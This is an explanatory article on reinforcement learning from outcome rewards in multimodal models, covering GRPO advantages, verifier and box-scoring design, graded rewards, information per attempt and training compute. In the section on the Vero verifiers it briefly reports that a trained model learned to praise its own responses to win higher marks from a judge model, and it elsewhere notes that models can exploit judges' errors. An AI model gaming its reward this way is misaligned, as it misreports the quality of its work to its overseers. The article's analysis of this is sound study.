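# Reinforcement learning from outcome rewards in large multimodal models: reward design and sample efficiency

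## What does it mean to train a multimodal model on outcomes?

A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images, video or audio as input. Developers can train one by letting it attempt tasks and scoring only the outcome of each attempt, a method called reinforcement learning from outcome rewards. For example, the model receives a chart and a question about it, then writes out some reasoning and an answer. A program scores the answer but not the reasoning, returning 1 if the answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. Training then makes responses like those that scored 1 more probable and responses like those that scored 0 less probable. The same method works for a model that navigates websites or controls a robot arm, where the score records whether the model completed the task.

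An *attempt* (called a rollout or trajectory in papers) is one complete run at one task, including the model's reasoning, its actions, their results and the final answer. The *outcome reward* is the score at the end, while a *process reward* scores the steps along the way. A *verifier* is a program that checks the result against a known answer, and training with one is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

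### The model and its training stages

A vision-language model is a multimodal model that takes images as input. It usually has three parts. A *vision encoder* cuts the image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A *projector* (also called a merger or connector) converts those lists into the form the language model uses to represent words. The *language model*, by far the largest part, processes the image and text together and writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

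Qwen3-VL, a family of openly available models from Alibaba's Qwen team, follows this plan. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the larger versions use an encoder with about 400 million parameters, while the flagship model has 235 billion in total. A two-layer network merges each two-by-two block of patch features into one visual token. Features from three depths of the encoder also go directly into the first three layers of the language model, giving it a second source of fine visual detail.

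After the projector, the image is part of the prompt. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that in the older Qwen2.5-VL, the patch vectors enter the context "like the embedding of any other token". The model then outputs ordinary text, with a probability for every token, which is all that the reinforcement learning methods developed for text require. Researchers could therefore apply those methods to images almost unchanged. However, the methods do not treat the image specially in any way, which causes some of the problems.

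Reinforcement learning is the last of several training stages. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) gives the common order: train a vision encoder or take an existing one, align the projector with an existing language model, fine-tune all the parts on example responses, then apply reinforcement learning. Some models, including ZAYA1-VL-8B, skip the last stage. Some developers depart from this order by mixing images into the language model's own pretraining from early on. This could integrate vision and language more closely, but it requires much more image-text data and can make early training unstable.

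The Qwen team first trained the projector alone on 67 billion tokens, with the other two parts frozen. It then trained all three parts together on about 2.1 trillion more tokens, far more than the later stages used, in sequences that grew from 8,192 to 262,144 tokens.

| Stage | What the model learns from | Amount in Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Predicting the next token in captions, documents, video and plain text | about 2.2 trillion tokens |
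| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Reproducing example responses token by token | about 1.2 million examples |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | One score for each of the model's own attempts | about 30,000 tasks |

The units differ from row to row, and the last row leaves out a good deal of computation because the model attempts each task many times. (A further reinforcement learning phase covers more general tasks, with other models scoring the answers that no rule can check.) The bigger change is in what people have to supply. In supervised fine-tuning, a person or a stronger model writes a good response, and every token of it becomes a target. Reinforcement learning requires only a way to recognise a good result, since the model produces the response itself and receives a single number as feedback.

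### One question through the loop

A model might be shown a bar chart of a shop's monthly sales and asked how many more units the shop sold in March than in January. The right answer is 15. The model being trained is called the *policy*, a term that describes it as a probability distribution over what to write next. It answers the question eight times, and the attempts differ because it draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities. In one attempt it misreads the height of the March bar, in another it reads both bars correctly but subtracts incorrectly, and in another it reads the February bar by mistake. Two of the eight attempts end in 15.

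Each attempt puts its final answer in a marked box so the verifier can find it. The two attempts that answered 15 score 1 and the other six score 0. These eight attempts form a *group*, and the group's average score is 0.25. Training then changes the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the tokens in the two attempts that scored above average and lower the probability of the tokens in the six that scored below it. The process repeats with the next question, and over many thousands of repetitions the average score climbs.

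The proof that this pushes the average score in the right direction is short. Write $x$ for the task (image and question together), $y$ for an attempt, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces it, and $r(x,y)$ for its score. The quantity to maximise is the expected score,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

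Now differentiate. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \,\nabla \log \pi$,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

This is the *policy gradient*. The right-hand side is an average over the model's own attempts, so a few sampled attempts give an estimate of it. The score appears only as a multiplier, so the verifier doesn't need to be differentiable. It can be a string comparison, a physics simulator or a human grader. Because the log-probability of an attempt is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the same score multiplies the gradient of every token's log-probability.

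With scores of 0 and 1 the formula as it stands is noisy: failures contribute nothing, and successes all push upward however easy the task was. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the score helps, and it leaves the expected gradient alone, because

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

An attempt's *advantage* is its score minus the baseline, or how much better it did than expected. Most algorithms in this field differ mainly in how they choose the baseline.

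### GRPO, with numbers

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, takes the baseline from the group itself. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For attempt $i$ in a group,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

In the sales example the scores are two 1s and six 0s. The mean is 0.25. The variance is $0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.1875$, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. Each success gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73$ and each failure gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$. The eight advantages sum to zero. (Code that computes the standard deviation with $n-1$ in place of $n$ arrives at +1.62 and −0.54, which changes the size of the step but not its direction.)

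When scores are either 0 or 1 and a share $p$ of the group succeeds, each success gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failure gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. Training therefore pushes the model harder towards rarer successes. For example, a single success among eight attempts would get +2.65, and each of the seven failures would get −0.38.

Every token of an attempt receives the same number. If one of the two successful attempts runs to 600 tokens, all 600 receive +1.73, including filler and any mistakes that didn't change the answer. For example, if the model read both bars five units too high, the errors would cancel in the subtraction, the answer would still be 15, and training would reinforce the misreading. The original objective also averages over the attempt's length, so a token in a long attempt counts for less than a token in a short one.

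Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Where to Look*, write this out for images. They split a response into a part that describes the picture and a part that reasons from the description, and the gradient splits the same way:

$$r \cdot \big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{description} \mid \text{image, question}) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{reasoning} \mid \text{description, question})\big).$$

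The same outcome multiplies both terms, so training makes a wrong description more likely when it leads to a right answer and a careful description less likely when an arithmetic slip follows it. The split is a simplification because the second term leaves out the image, while a real language model can go back to the visual tokens at any point as it reasons. The outcome would still be a shared multiplier without this simplification.

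The full GRPO algorithm adds two restraints. The attempts come from a slightly older copy of the model, or sometimes a much older one in large runs where sampling and training happen at the same time. GRPO therefore multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. The first restraint removes the incentive to push this ratio outside a narrow band around 1. The second is a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a fixed reference copy, though some later variants drop it.

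Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO, trains a second model to predict the final score from each point in an attempt and uses that prediction as the baseline. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) calculates advantages as GRPO does but, as *HISPO* (2026) explains, uses one probability ratio for the whole response instead of one for each token.

DeepSeek objected to PPO partly because its second model is typically about as large as the first and so takes up a lot of memory. The second model must also predict the outcome at every token, and it is hard to train well when only the last token earns a score. GRPO drops this model, but Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that practitioners often sample far more responses per prompt with GRPO than with PPO, because a response's advantage depends entirely on how its score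 compares with those of the other responses to the same prompt. The DeepSeek team sampled 64 for each question.

### From REINFORCE to images

Ronald Williams published the estimator in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its simplest form for a language model, which uses the raw score of the whole attempt as the advantage at every token.

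For a long time, reinforcement learning was hard to use on language because it needs a score, and no program can check, for example, whether a summary is good. *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) traces the solution to Paul Christiano and colleagues, who in 2017 trained game-playing and robotic agents using people's comparisons of pairs of behaviours. A reward model learned to predict which of the two a person would prefer, and its prediction served as the score. In 2022 OpenAI scaled this method up to language models with InstructGPT. It fine-tuned a model on human demonstrations, trained a reward model on human comparisons, and then ran PPO against the reward model.

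*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO, but it scored the model's attempts with a learned reward model rather than a verifier. Training on about 144,000 questions raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. In November 2024, Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, replaced the learned score with a program's check on tasks such as mathematics and introduced the name RLVR.

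DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. It first ran GRPO directly on a pretrained model, without fine-tuning it on examples, and the model began to produce long chains of reasoning. DeepSeek then used this model, R1-Zero, to seed a longer pipeline that alternated between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Multimodal versions followed within weeks, including three influential ones in March 2025. Vision-R1 fine-tuned a vision-language model on written-out reasoning about images, then trained it with GRPO on mathematics problems with figures. MM-Eureka applied simple rule-based rewards to multimodal mathematics. Visual-RFT departed further from the text-only method by rewarding perception itself, for example by how well a predicted box overlapped the correct one. By mid-2025, Wu and colleagues had organised more than 200 works on reinforcement learning for vision, a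 category that also includes image generation and robot control.

### What the training now costs

In early 2025, reinforcement learning was a finishing step that took little compute. In the December 2026 lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) compares the GPU-hours used for reinforcement learning and for pretraining in three models.

| Model | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
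|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
| Beam (October 2026) | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | more than 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | about 0.11 million (estimate) | about 0.44 million | about 4 times (estimate) |

Beam is the first open model from the American company Reflection AI. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports that the company is betting on a model that finishes tasks in fewer tokens than others of its size. Beam's reinforcement learning run used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks and produced more than 100 million attempts, or at most about four GPU-minutes per attempt, including model updates.

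Lambert gives two important caveats. Thinking Machines Lab, the maker of Inkling 2 Small, reported how long pretraining took but not how many GPUs it used, so the fourfold ratio depends on a guess at that number. GPU-hours also don't measure how busy the chips were. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, which uses less of a GPU's arithmetic capacity than pretraining does, so its share of the calculations (FLOPs) is smaller than its share of the hours. A ratio of 1.7 in hours could well be less than 1 in FLOPs. Even so, the increase from 5% to well over 100% is too large for these corrections to explain.

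The table is also not specific to multimodal models. DeepSeek-R1 takes only text. Inkling 2 Small takes images, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) credits part of its improvement to "a large, unified RL run". But the training included hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks, so the model's ratio doesn't show what visual training requires on its own.

Lambert reproduces figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis for the combined computing of Anthropic and OpenAI. They put post-training, including reinforcement learning, at 5% of the total in early 2024 and 55% in late 2026. Pretraining falls from 67% to 7% over the same period. The figures for the later quarters are estimates.

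How much a model improves with each attempt, its *sample efficiency*, matters a great deal when sampling and scoring attempts takes more machine time than pretraining did. A figure for sample efficiency means little without its unit, which may be the task, the attempt, the token, the judgment or the GPU-hour. Several features of the training loop reduce it. An answer about an image is often a box, a description or the state of a robot's workspace, and someone has to convert it into a numerical reward. A single 0 or 1 carries little information, and when every attempt in a group gets the same score, GRPO has no differences to learn from. One score for thousands of tokens doesn't show which tokens contributed to it. A model can also reach the right answer without using the image. Where no program can check the result, a person or another model has to judge it, which costs money and introduces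 errors that the model can learn to exploit. Recorded attempts from an earlier model can't be used directly in the policy gradient, because the formula averages over attempts by the current model.

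## How is an answer about an image turned into a reward?

The sales question was easy to score because a program only had to compare two numbers. Answers about images can also be names, letters, clicks, boxes, sequences of steps or whole paragraphs. Each form needs its own rule for computing the reward, so a training run with many kinds of task needs many rules.

### Ten verifiers in one training run

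*Vero* (Sarch, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained several vision-language models on 600,000 tasks from 59 datasets and sent each answer to one of ten verifiers, depending on the answer's type.

| Verifier | Example | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| String match | What kind of bird is this? "Seagull" | 1 if the text is the same, ignoring trivial differences such as capitals |
| List match | Name the furniture: "sofa" or "couch" | 1 if the answer matches any accepted word |
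| Multiple choice | Is anything blocking the robot's way to the drawer? "B" | 1 if the letter is right |
| Number | How large is the angle? "126" | 1 if the value is right, sometimes within a tolerance |
| Ordering | Put the shuffled pieces of a picture in order | 1 for the exact order, a small part of that for the right items in the wrong order |
| Web action | Choose the next step on a web page | Share of the fields (action, target, value) that are right |
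| Click | Point to the search button | 1 if the point falls inside the button's box |
| Boxes | Where are the surveillance cameras? | 0 to 1, from how well the boxes match the true ones |
| Instruction checks | Describe the photo in under 50 words and mention the weather | Share of the instructions followed |
| Another model's score | Write an upbeat caption for this photo | A mark from 1 to 10, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 |

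Qwen3-32B, a text-only model, marks open answers by comparing each response with a reference answer. It doesn't receive the image, so if a caption correctly mentions a red car that the reference leaves out, the judge cannot confirm that the car is there. Its instructions also give the lowest mark to any response that praises itself, a tactic the trained model had learned in early runs.

To test whether using ten verifiers was worthwhile, Sarch and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same tasks with only one, Math-Verify. This open-source checker compares the model's answer with the reference answer as text, then tries to parse both as mathematics.

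| Category (number of benchmarks) | Before training | Math-Verify only | Ten verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts and text in images (6) | 57.6 | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| Science and mathematics (4) | 41.0 | 46.1 | 46.7 |
| Spatial reasoning and actions (5) | 55.1 | 58.5 | 59.4 |
| Knowledge and recognition (4) | 49.4 | 50.1 | 53.5 |
| Locating, counting and searching (8) | 50.1 | 51.0 | 55.0 |
| Captions and instructions (3) | 64.8 | 34.3 | 70.6 |
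| All 30 benchmarks | 52.4 | 51.8 | 57.2 |

Captions and instructions account for about two thirds of the 5.4-point difference, although they make up only three of the 30 benchmarks. A caption almost never matches its reference word for word, so Math-Verify scores nearly every caption 0. The model therefore gets no guidance on a sixth of its tasks, while the rest reward short answers. In a separate run without caption or instruction tasks, the model began giving terse answers to everything, and its score on captions and instructions fell to 26.8. On the other 27 benchmarks, the ten verifiers gained about 2 points on average over Math-Verify. Most of this gain came from locating objects and from general knowledge. On charts and mathematics, Math-Verify did almost as well.

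### Scoring a box

The usual measure of how well a predicted box fits the true one is *intersection over union*, or IoU. It is the area that the two boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Suppose the model predicts a box with corners at (0,0) and (10,10), and the true box has corners at (5,0) and (15,10). Each has an area of 100. Their overlap is 5 wide and 10 high, an area of 50, and together they cover 100 + 100 − 50 = 150. The intersection over union (IoU) is 50/150, or about 0.33. Many verifiers count a box as correct only if its IoU is at least 0.5, so this one would score 0 even though it covers half of the true box.

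A fixed IoU threshold allows far fewer pixels of error for a small object than for a large one. In the Princeton data, the box around one surveillance camera is 20 units wide, on a grid that runs from 0 to 1,000 across the image. A predicted box of the right size but 7 units too far to the right has an IoU of 13/27, or 0.48, and fails. For an object 200 units wide, the predicted box could be 66 units too far to the right and still pass.

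When an image contains several objects, the verifier must first pair the predicted boxes one-to-one with the true ones. Otherwise a model could draw five boxes around the easiest object and get credit for all of them. Sarch and colleagues use the Hungarian algorithm to find the best pairing. The verifier can then calculate an F1 score, which balances precision (the share of predicted boxes that are right) against recall (the share of true objects found). For example, if an image has three cameras and the model draws four boxes, two of which match, precision is 2/4, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.57.

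Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-RFT++*, score boxes differently. In this extension of the earlier Visual-RFT, the model states a confidence with each box, and the reward is a sum of three terms:

$$R = R_{\text{IoU}} + R_{\text{confidence}} + R_{\text{format}}.$$

The first term is the average IoU of the predicted boxes, counting any box that has no match above the threshold as 0. The second averages the stated confidence $c$ for boxes that match and $1-c$ for boxes that don't. The third checks that the response has the required layout.

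Both averages run over the predicted boxes only, so the formula as written doesn't penalise missed objects. In a photo of five dogs, one perfect box with full confidence earns the maximum reward, even though its F1 score is only 0.33. The confidence term also doesn't teach the model to report how likely it is to be right. If a box has probability $p$ of matching, its expected confidence reward is $pc + (1-p)(1-c)$. This is linear in $c$, so the model maximises it by stating a confidence of 1 whenever $p$ is above one half and 0 whenever it is below. A squared-error penalty would teach the model to report $p$ itself.

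Even so, the reward worked well in few-shot detection. With eight training images for each of eight kinds of object, it raised Qwen2-VL-2B's mean average precision, a standard detection score, from 19.6 to 47.4, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to 30.2. The choice of threshold mattered less than the choice of method. Lowering the threshold from the default of 0.5 to 0.3, which accepts less accurate boxes, gave 45.1, and raising it to 0.7, which leaves fewer successes to learn from, gave 43.6.

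### All-or-nothing or partial credit

A *binary* reward is either 0 or 1, while a *graded* reward can take values in between. The difference matters most when the model is still poor at a task. Suppose four attempts to locate an object have IoUs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, all four score 0, so every advantage is 0 and GRPO gets no training signal from them. If the IoU itself is the reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.112, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Training then favours the closer boxes, even though none reaches the threshold.

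The Chinese company Moonshot AI uses graded rewards for most visual tasks in its model K2.5. According to the Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, the rewards are:

- **Boxes:** an F1 score in which each matched pair counts according to its IoU.
- **Points:** an F1 score in which a point counts for less the farther it lies from its target, following a bell-shaped curve.
- **Outlines:** the IoU of the two shapes, after a program fills in the outline that the model drew as a polygon.
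- **Text in images:** the number of single-character edits needed to turn the model's transcription into the true text, adjusted for length. One wrong character in a nine-character invoice number costs about a ninth of the reward.
- **Counting:** the distance from the true count, so 11 is a better answer than 3 when there are 12 birds.

For its complex visual puzzles, the company uses an earlier model, Kimi K2, as the verifier.

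Liu and colleagues compared binary and graded rewards on questions with short text answers. The binary reward required an exact match with the reference. The graded reward was a word-level F1 score, so "Golden Gate" would earn 0.8 when the reference is "Golden Gate Bridge". They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with each reward, using three random seeds, on two tasks. In one, the model writes code to repair a distorted image before answering, and in the other it searches the web.

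| Share of answers exactly right | Before training | Exact-match reward | Word-overlap reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing images with code | 21.5% | 32.0% | 35.0% |
| Searching the web | 46.7% | 48.0% | 55.3% |

Training with the graded reward led to more exact matches than training with the binary reward, even though exact matches are what the binary reward measures. The test sets have only 200 coding questions and 150 search questions, so the differences are about 6 and 11 questions. The standard deviations across seeds were between 0.7 and 1.2 points, which makes the search result fairly convincing and the coding result less so.

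Partial credit can also reward the wrong things. "Brooklyn Bridge" would earn 0.4 when the correct answer is "Golden Gate Bridge", because the two share a word. In the coding task, partial credit made the model worse. When Liu and colleagues rewarded code for resembling a reference program, the trained model's word-overlap score was 28.4, below the untrained model's 32.1. There are many ways to write code that rotates an image, and a reward for similarity penalises all but one of them. When they instead gave a reward of 1 to any step in which the model wrote a block of code, whatever the code did, the score reached 50.7.

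### When tiny differences look large

Graded rewards have a catch when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Take four attempts with IoUs of 0.40, 0.41, 0.42 and 0.43. The mean is 0.415 and the standard deviation is 0.0112, a tenth of what it was for 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. This happens because adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged:

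$$\frac{(a r_i + b) - (a \bar r + b)}{a\,\sigma} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}.$$

If two boxes of the same size are offset only horizontally, shifting one by about 1% of its width is enough to change their IoU from 0.40 to 0.41. Two people drawing the box by hand would probably disagree by more than that. GRPO still makes as large an update for this difference as it would for a real improvement.

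The simplest remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as a variant called Dr. GRPO and *Kimi K2.5* both do. The advantages in the second group then shrink to between −0.015 and +0.015, as they should. But when training mixes different tasks, those with widely spread scores dominate the update. A mathematics question that two of four attempts get right has advantages of +0.5 and −0.5, more than 30 times as large as those in the second group.

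Another variant, EMA-GRPO, divides by a running average of the standard deviation for each type of task. If a typical group of box-drawing attempts has a standard deviation of 0.112, the first group's advantages still reach 1.34, while the second group's reach only 0.13. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *OpenVLThinkerV2* that a few extreme scores can distort the running average, and that it lags when the model suddenly improves.

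Their alternative, Gaussian GRPO, discards the sizes of the rewards and keeps only their order. It ranks the $N$ rewards from lowest to highest and gives each one the value found at the corresponding point of a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1):

$$A_i = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\text{rank}(r_i) - 0.5}{N}\right).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ takes a share of the standard normal distribution and returns the value below which that share lies. Attempts with tied rewards each get the average of their $\Phi^{-1}$ values. For four attempts without ties, the advantages are −1.15, −0.32, +0.32 and +1.15.

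Ranking limits the influence of an outlier, but it still treats tiny differences like large ones. When attempts are ranked within their own group, scores from 0.40 to 0.43 produce the same advantages as scores from 0.1 to 0.4. Ranking attempts at many questions together would keep near-equal attempts close, but an attempt could then rank high just because its question was easy.

Hu and colleagues also say that their method forces the advantages for every task into a standard normal distribution. This can't be true of binary rewards, because tied attempts get the same advantage, which leaves at most two distinct values. In the sales example, the two successes would get +1.21 and the six failures −0.40, with a variance of 0.49 instead of 1.

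Gaussian GRPO did modestly better than ordinary GRPO when Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on a mixture of tasks and tested it in six categories. The average across categories rose from 72.5 to 75.7 with ordinary GRPO and to about 76.6 with Gaussian GRPO. Compared with ordinary GRPO, Gaussian GRPO gained most on charts (1.8 points) and lost slightly on mathematics (0.3 points). The finished model, which also had a reward for keeping responses within a target length and a penalty for sampling too randomly or too predictably, reached 77.6. More than half of its lead over ordinary GRPO came from these additions.

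### Adding up several rewards

Most developers also add a *format reward* for putting the reasoning and the answer where the verifier expects them. Sarch and colleagues combine it with accuracy as follows:

$$R = 0.8\,R_{\text{accuracy}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{length}}.$$

The format score is 0 if the response lacks separate, marked sections for reasoning and answer. For short, definite answers, it drops to 0.5 if the final result isn't in exactly one marked box. The length term is 0 for most responses, but it falls steadily from 0 to −1 over the last 2,048 tokens before the limit. A correct, well-formatted answer that reaches the limit scores 0.8 + 0.2 − 1 = 0.

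With GRPO, the effective weight of each term changes from group to group. When every attempt has the right format, the format term adds the same 0.2 to each score and cancels out. When every attempt is wrong, only the format term can make the scores differ. Suppose four wrong attempts are well formatted, except that one lacks its box. The scores are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and the advantages are +0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last. A group with three right answers and one wrong one would have the same advantages. The format term's nominal weight of 20% doesn't limit its influence here, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight.

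Liu and colleagues give the three terms in their reward for boxes equal weight. The detection score fell from 47.4 to 45.7 when they halved the weight on format, to 45.0 when they halved the weight on confidence, and to 44.0 when they halved the weight on IoU. All three terms seem to help, but the differences are small and the scores are given without any measure of variation between runs.

A model rewarded for staying within a strict token budget may fail to use extra tokens when a hard problem needs them. *Kimi K2.5* addresses this by alternating between training with the budget and training without it. In the budgeted phase, a correct answer that exceeds the budget scores 0, but only on problems that the model already solves often enough. On an earlier text-only model, this method cut output length by 25% to 30% with little loss of accuracy.

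### Making answers checkable

A good rule still fails if the reference answer is in the wrong form. Sarch and colleagues used a language model to sort the reference answers for most categories into letters, numbers and text, and then used a program to rewrite them. For example, the program changes "Option (C)" to C, "$327,000" to 327000, 60° to 60 and 8/3 to 2.6667.

The team discarded questions whose answers fit none of their rules, such as "AC = 4, BD = 4" (two values), "b = a cos C" (an algebraic expression) and the coordinates (5.2, 0). They also dropped a question whose answer was "isosceles triangle", because a string match would reject reasonable rewordings. Where several people had answered the same question, the team removed it if their answers differed too much, as when one wrote "fish", another "float" and another "tow".

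Other questions were themselves flawed. A larger vision-language model screened them for five problems: an image unrelated to the question, ambiguous wording, a language other than English, no single answer visible in the image, and an expected answer more precise than the image allows. For example, one question expected the answer 20.76% from a pie chart with no percentage labels. Another asked for the citizenship of the person in the picture, which showed only chromosomes under a microscope.

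The team also excluded datasets of yes-or-no questions, where guessing succeeds half the time, and checked about 50 examples from each remaining dataset by hand. They kept a dataset only if fewer than 5% of its examples appeared to contain errors. A sample of 50 is too small to guarantee an error rate below 5%, because the true rate could be nearly 6% even if the sample contained no errors.

This cleaning had mixed effects. Rewriting and filtering the answers raised the score for knowledge and recognition from 62.5 to 64.6, but barely changed the scores for charts or for science and mathematics. Screening the questions raised the spatial reasoning score from 56.3 to 58.2 but lowered the science and mathematics score from 45.4 to 43.6. Sarch and colleagues still applied both steps wherever they could, because they judged that the largest gains outweighed the losses.

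## How much can a model learn from one outcome?

A pass-or-fail score carries at most one *bit* of information, the amount in the toss of a fair coin. It usually carries less, because the result is often predictable. If a model almost always fails a task, one more failure provides very little information.

An event with probability $q$ carries $-\log_2 q$ bits, so rarer events carry more. A model's *pass rate* $p$ is the probability that it succeeds at a given task in one attempt. Averaging over success and failure gives the most that one outcome can convey:

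$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

| Pass rate | Bits in a success | Bits in a failure | Average bits per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.415 | 0.811 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.0145 | 0.081 |
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |

A rare success is very informative, but the model has to fail many times to get it. At a pass rate of 0.01, each attempt gives about 0.081 bits on average, so 100 attempts give about 8 bits, as many as eight attempts at a pass rate of 0.5. Very easy tasks are no better, since a pass rate of 0.99 also gives 0.081 bits per attempt.

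In supervised fine-tuning, an example that shows the right answer always provides the full 6.64 bits, but someone has to supply that answer. If the developer finds it by sampling the model and checking the results, the yield is again at most 0.081 bits per attempt.

The scores within a group also carry overlapping information. Suppose the eight answers to the sales question were 15, 15, 10, 10, 10, 20, 20 and 5. Only one answer can be right, and attempts with the same answer get the same score. The scores can therefore form only five patterns, one for each of the four distinct answers being right and one for all of them being wrong. The group carries at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits about the right answer, compared with 6.5 bits for eight independent outcomes at a pass rate of 0.25.

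### From bits per attempt to bits per token

What matters for the cost of training is the information gained per unit of computation, which is a product of two factors:

$$\frac{\text{bits}}{\text{computation}} = \frac{\text{attempts}}{\text{computation}} \times \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{attempt}}.$$

Training on outcomes can do badly on both. Long attempts make the first factor small, and hard tasks make the second small.

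Toby Ord estimated the gap between this kind of training and pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pretraining, the model learns from every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, or 11 after accounting for how common each token is. Late in pretraining, the context makes most tokens easy to predict, so each provides only about 3 bits.

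A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets a score, so it receives less than 0.0001 bits of information per token. Ord assumes a million tokens per attempt for long agent tasks, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. Pretraining would then offer about 30,000 times as much information per token as reasoning tasks and 3 million times as much as agent tasks.

The estimate for reasoning is well grounded, because DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and an updated version used about 23,000. The figure of a million tokens for agent tasks is a guess. Both estimates assume a pass rate of 0.5. At a pass rate of 0.01, an attempt of 10,000 tokens yields 0.000008 bits per token.

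These are upper limits, and Ord accepts that a model may not reach them in either kind of training. Ord also accepts that some information is more useful than other information. Whether the model succeeded at a task is nearly always relevant to that task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment is not. Ord therefore predicts only that reinforcement learning will produce deep skill in the areas developers train, but fewer unplanned abilities elsewhere.

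### Why a few bits can go a long way

The limit of one bit applies only to pass-or-fail scores. Gaussian GRPO, for example, ranks the attempts in each group by score. Eight attempts without ties can be ranked in $8!$ ways, so a group of eight can carry up to $\log_2 8! = 15.3$ bits, or 1.9 per attempt. A score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few. Feedback on every token, which some methods covered later provide, could carry far more.

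A more basic objection is that counting bits ignores their relevance to the task. Most of the information in pretraining, such as wording and names, has little to do with solving a particular task, while all of the information in an outcome concerns whether the model solved it. A person who knows ten routes to the station needs only 3.3 bits to learn which is fastest, but would need far more to learn the map of the city. Similarly, a model that can already read charts and do arithmetic may need only a few bits to learn which of its existing approaches work best.

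This would also explain why reinforcement learning needs a pretrained model to start from. An untrained model that picks one token at random from 100,000 has a pass rate of 0.00001 even on a one-token answer, so each outcome carries 0.0002 bits of information.

Even a very large run produces little outcome information. Reflection AI's Beam model made more than 100 million attempts. If each had earned only a pass or a fail, 100 million outcomes would carry at most 12.5 megabytes of information, about as much as a few photographs. If training on outcomes mainly selects among things the model can already do, very little data should change its behaviour a lot. Several teams have tested this, nearly always with text-only models and mathematics problems.

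### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small text-only model specialised in mathematics. They compared training on 1,209 problems with training on one. The average covers six mathematics tests, including MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

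| What the model received | MATH-500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| One worked example in the prompt, no training | 59.0% | 25.5% |
| Reward for a readable final answer, right or wrong (1,209 problems) | 65.0% | 28.7% |
| Reward for correct answers to one algebra problem | 72.8% | 35.0% |
| Reward for correct answers to one geometry problem | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| Reward for correct answers to 1,209 problems | 73.6% | 35.9% |

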